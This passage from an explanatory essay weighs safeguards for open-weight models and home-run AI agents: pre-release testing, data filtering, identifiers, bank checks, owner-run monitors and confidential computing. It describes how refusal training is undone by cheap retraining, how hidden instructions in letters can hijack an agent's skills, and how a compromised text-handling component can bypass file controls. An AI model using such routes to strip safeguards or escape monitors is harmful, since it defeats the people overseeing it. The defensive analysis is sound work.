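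Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one. A test can miss what someone with better data or more patience could achieve, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

Governments can test models too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack.

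Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The test therefore warned defenders but did not prevent the release. Such warnings are useful only if they arrive quickly. A former US official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that American testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

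Developers can also release a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.ai, first let approved security companies examine the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it was describing its own release. The delay gave defenders time to prepare but did not make the model harmless. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

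Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add protection later. Testing doesn't reduce users' privacy, but it does little to prevent ordinary fraud, because a model that can write a genuine invoice can also write a false one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned enough to answer them. Someone with the weights can undo the refusal training with a little more training. Casper and colleagues report that even methods designed to resist such tampering have failed within several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them.

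In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning about dangerous biology by filtering its training data in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with the subject and kept any document with fewer than two. A small language model then classified the rest by their meaning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the main training data.

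They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. On the harder version of a test of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they performed about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with protections added after training.

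Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Getting good training material could be much harder. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could require scarcer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much difficulty this would add.

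Filtering also works less well for an agent that can search the web. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models could use that answer. An extra protection applied after training blocked this, but no defence stopped an attack that combined retraining the model with giving it documents. In some cases the person could have read the document themselves, so the model may not have added much danger.

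Later work suggests that developers can make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as a model trained with filtering alone. But the experiment suppressed medical knowledge, which the household's agent needs to interpret the clinic's letter. Developers would have to remove a much narrower subject without damaging the useful knowledge around it.

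This is feasible for some biological knowledge because it appears in relatively few documents. It is much harder for hacking, since people who defend networks need to understand how others attack them. It won't work for knowledge of how to write false invoices.

### Rules at model libraries and add-on markets

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can remove a model or require information from anyone who wants to download it. The Open Source Initiative cites figures from Hugging Face showing that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads there. A site could therefore check the models behind much ordinary use with fairly little work. But Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and someone looking for a dangerous one can choose from all of them.

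Casper and colleagues say that people have already published thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and that model libraries struggle to find models that break their rules. One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that such copies often lose the original's restrictions. If a library deletes the copy, people can still share it elsewhere.

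Tse and colleagues consider identity checks at model libraries one of the main controls left after a model is released. The checks would slow down casual misuse and might help investigators find the first person to download a model. They would also create a list of people who wanted a private assistant, and would not cover copies passed from one person to another.

The case for checks is stronger for markets that distribute agents' add-ons, because they can inspect the software without collecting anything about its users. A market could scan each add-on, or "skill", before listing it and warn owners when it removes one. Scanning wouldn't catch everything because, as Pirch and colleagues explain, the model chooses which tools a skill uses only when it carries out the task. A skill could file one household's invoices correctly but send another's to a stranger because the model read a hidden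 instruction in a letter.

### Giving agents identifiers

The household's bank might accept payments from a home-run agent more readily if it knew who was responsible for the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, so two households using the same model would have different ones. Each identifier would come with other information, such as the system's safety record. Cryptographic signatures could prevent people from altering or forging an identifier, or attaching another agent's identifier to their own agent.

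In one of the paper's examples, a person has an agent create several others to make scam calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier, and when victims complain, the police use the identifiers to trace the calls back to the original agent and its owner. The police might also be able to find the owner from internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time.

A provider could issue identifiers to the agents it hosts, but it is less clear who would issue them to agents that people run themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Without such a service, a website that required identifiers could shut out self-run agents or force their owners to use a provider.

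The service could check who owns an agent much more easily than how the agent behaves. An owner could get one version of the software certified and change the software the next day. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats linking an agent to a person and certifying its behaviour as separate tasks. It also warns that certificates can mislead. The company TRUSTe used to certify websites' privacy practices, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

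If an agent always used the same identifier, a bank, a bookshop and a clinic could combine their records of one household. AI Frontiers describes a way to prevent this by having the agent use a different identifier with each organisation. The bank would know that a real person was responsible for the agent but couldn't match its records with the bookshop's. Someone would still need to be able to reveal the owner after a serious crime, and the record of who owns the agent could leak or a government could demand it.

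None of this is standard yet. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft project for the US standards institute NIST. The project would adapt existing login systems so that organisations could trace an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST scheduled a talk on its next steps for November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In July, a contributor to a report by OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, wrote that there was still no standard way to establish which agent had acted on whose authority.

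### Checks by websites and banks

A website can make agents carry identifiers only if it can recognise the ones that don't. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that it could not distinguish the assistant from a human customer.

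A court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned it on 4 August and sent the case back (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The judges called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person" and reasoned that it was Perplexity's users who accessed Amazon (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win under one federal hacking law, but the same reasoning would apply even more clearly to an agent that someone runs at home, because no company operates any part of it.

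Websites can still limit how quickly any visitor acts, or ask for proof that the visitor is human. Such measures could reduce everyone's privacy, because a shop that can't tell agents from people may ask all its customers to prove who they are, including those who have never used an agent.

Banks are in a better position because they already know their customers and have to process the payments. A bank could give the household's agent its own card with a $200 limit, delay the first payment to a new recipient, or ask one of the adults to confirm it. These checks work whatever model the agent uses, and the bank learns little new from them. They are less effective against false invoices, since the victim usually approves the payment. A business that receives an unexpected invoice can protect itself better by calling the supposed sender on a number it already has.

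Companies that sell dangerous materials can also screen orders. Tse and colleagues mention screening by DNA suppliers, which could keep someone with instructions from a local model from getting the materials they need. Screening remains useful even if every safeguard in the model has failed.

### Monitors that the owner runs

The household could also run its own monitor to check the agent's actions and pause any that looked wrong. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this an oversight layer. If the agent tried to send the clinic's letter to the plumber, the monitor could hold the message and ask one of the adults. It could also record who approved what, which would help if someone later disputed a payment.

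The monitor needs to be out of the agent's reach. Pirch and colleagues found that in all four agents they tested, the part that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the part that handled incoming text. An attacker who took over the text-handling part could therefore get past the file controls too. It would be better to run the monitor as a separate program, under an account that the agent can't change.

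A monitor that runs at home and watches an agent doesn't have to send anything to a company, although it may let one adult in the household read another's messages. It helps against mistakes and hijacked agents, but an owner who wants to send false invoices will turn it off.

### Holding the owner responsible

Fraud is illegal whether a person or an agent writes the invoice. How well the law deters it depends partly on the chance of being caught. If a false invoice brings in $2,000 and the sender has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $40,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.05) before the expected loss outweighs the gain. If identifiers and bank records raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $4,000 would be enough.

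Liability for mistakes gives owners a reason to set sensible limits and perhaps buy insurance. It works less well when the harm is more than the owner could pay for, and it is unclear who else should pay. Tse and colleagues describe responsibility for harm from modified open-weight models as unsettled, and the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards and the person who used the model might all have contributed.

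Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that users are the most sensible people to hold liable because they decide what the AI does. That is reasonable for an agent that handles invoices, but less convincing when the owner set up the agent carefully and a stranger hijacked it through a software flaw.

### Privacy on a provider's servers

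Confidential computing could make some self-hosting unnecessary by preventing a provider from reading what its own servers process. Apple announced one such system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

1. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records a fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the software, in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite.
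2. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the server's encryption key.
3. The user's phone checks this statement against the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
4. A relay run by another company forwards the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
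5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data. Its software gives Apple's staff no way to log in and look at the request.

If Apple installed software that secretly saved requests, either its fingerprint would be missing from the log and phones would not use the server, or the software would be public and researchers could find the change. Users still have to trust the security hardware and the phone's software, which Apple designs.

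Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in sealed environments on Google's own AI chips, and the user's device checks these environments before sending any data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found that the timing of messages through the relay could help identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once.

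Someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat this kind of protection. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone has broken into Apple's or Google's systems. But the company that a user wants protection from owns the building where the servers are, so it has physical access to them.

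An agent is harder to protect than a single request because it has to keep information from one request to the next. The provider could encrypt the household's memory files and release the key only to a server that passes the checks.

Confidential computing could be enough for many people, because it would make a promise of no human review much easier to believe. Respondents in Zou's survey valued that promise more than any other.

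The same protection prevents the provider from investigating misuse. Under confidential computing, for example, Anthropic's investigators could not have read the conversations of the studio that ran fake dating profiles. The provider can run filters inside the sealed system to refuse dangerous requests, and could program them to report an account after repeated attempts. But every report would reveal something about a user, and investigators would have little evidence to judge whether the filter was wrong. The provider would also have to publish the rule for sending reports, which would reassure honest users but help dishonest ones avoid triggering it.

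### What the law says now

Laws and official guidance mostly cover companies that develop or use models. They place few duties on a household that runs an agent for itself.

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, including technical documents for regulators, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Incident reporting is likely to work poorly for open models, because the developer may never learn of incidents on other people's computers.

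Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes a model substantially can take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model, which is far more than a household could afford. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its rules for users.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, allows the state to restrict the private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana rule that required every home agent to carry an identifier would have to pass that test. The law doesn't protect fraud, and it can't override federal law. It also requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. Legislators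 in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar rights.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended that the government bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also want the United States to build up its own open models. Their recommendations have no legal force, and the chairmen will lose their posts in January when Democrats take control of the House. Even if Congress adopted the recommendations, households could keep using Chinese models such as Qwen.

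China has dealt with OpenClaw mainly through warnings. In early 2026, its industry ministry advised users to limit their agents' exposure to the internet and tighten access controls, but did not ban the program. Bloomberg reported in March that the authorities had also told state agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, not to install it on office computers. More general guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and tell users about security risks, according to Tse and colleagues. Enforcing any of this in a private home would be difficult.

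### Concentrated power or irreversible release

Supporters of widely owned AI worry that if a few companies ran everyone's agents, those companies could read millions of households' mail, and a government could order them to hand it over or shut the agents down. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June showed how quickly such an order can take effect. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin warned that AI could make surveillance and centralised power much stronger, and called for technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority.

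Mozilla organised a joint statement in 2023 whose signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but argued that closed models can be abused too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Outside researchers can look for flaws in an open-weight model without its developer's permission. Defenders can also run it on their own networks, whereas a hosted model might refuse to help them or become unavailable during an attack.

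People who oppose releasing the most capable weights reply that scrutiny is useful only if someone can act on what it reveals. If researchers discover that a hosted model can help make a weapon, its provider can quickly block those requests. No provider can do that for copies of an open-weight model, and publishing the finding alerts everyone who has one. Even rare safeguard failures matter, because one person can remove the safeguards and share the result with millions. Opponents can also point out that law, competition and confidential computing could limit a provider's power without making a dangerous model permanently available.

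Supporters of open release can reasonably reply that laws against surveillance depend on governments that may want to carry it out, and that a government can change those laws after everyone has come to depend on a few hosts. Keeping weights closed also may not keep the abilities scarce for long, since open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months. On this view, a release should be judged by the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models, hosted services and search engines.

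The two sides disagree partly about how useful those months are. A few months are enough to fix many software flaws, if defenders get access to the best models first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The time helps less against a biological threat if developing a vaccine or improving DNA screening takes years. Someone could therefore reasonably support open release of a model that is good at finding software flaws but oppose it for one equally good at designing viruses.

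The case for personal control also doesn't depend on releasing every model. A household can protect itself against a provider's decisions by owning its harness and memory, and it can use a modest local model to process its most private letters. Even Buterin has been willing to consider a temporary worldwide cut in industrial-scale computing, which would leave home computers alone, if AI became dangerous enough. But home-sized models keep improving, and if Osman's forecast is right, they match the best closed models about two years after those models appear. Regulators who restricted only the most capable models would have to decide what to do when an ordinary gaming computer could run a model with the same dangerous abilities.
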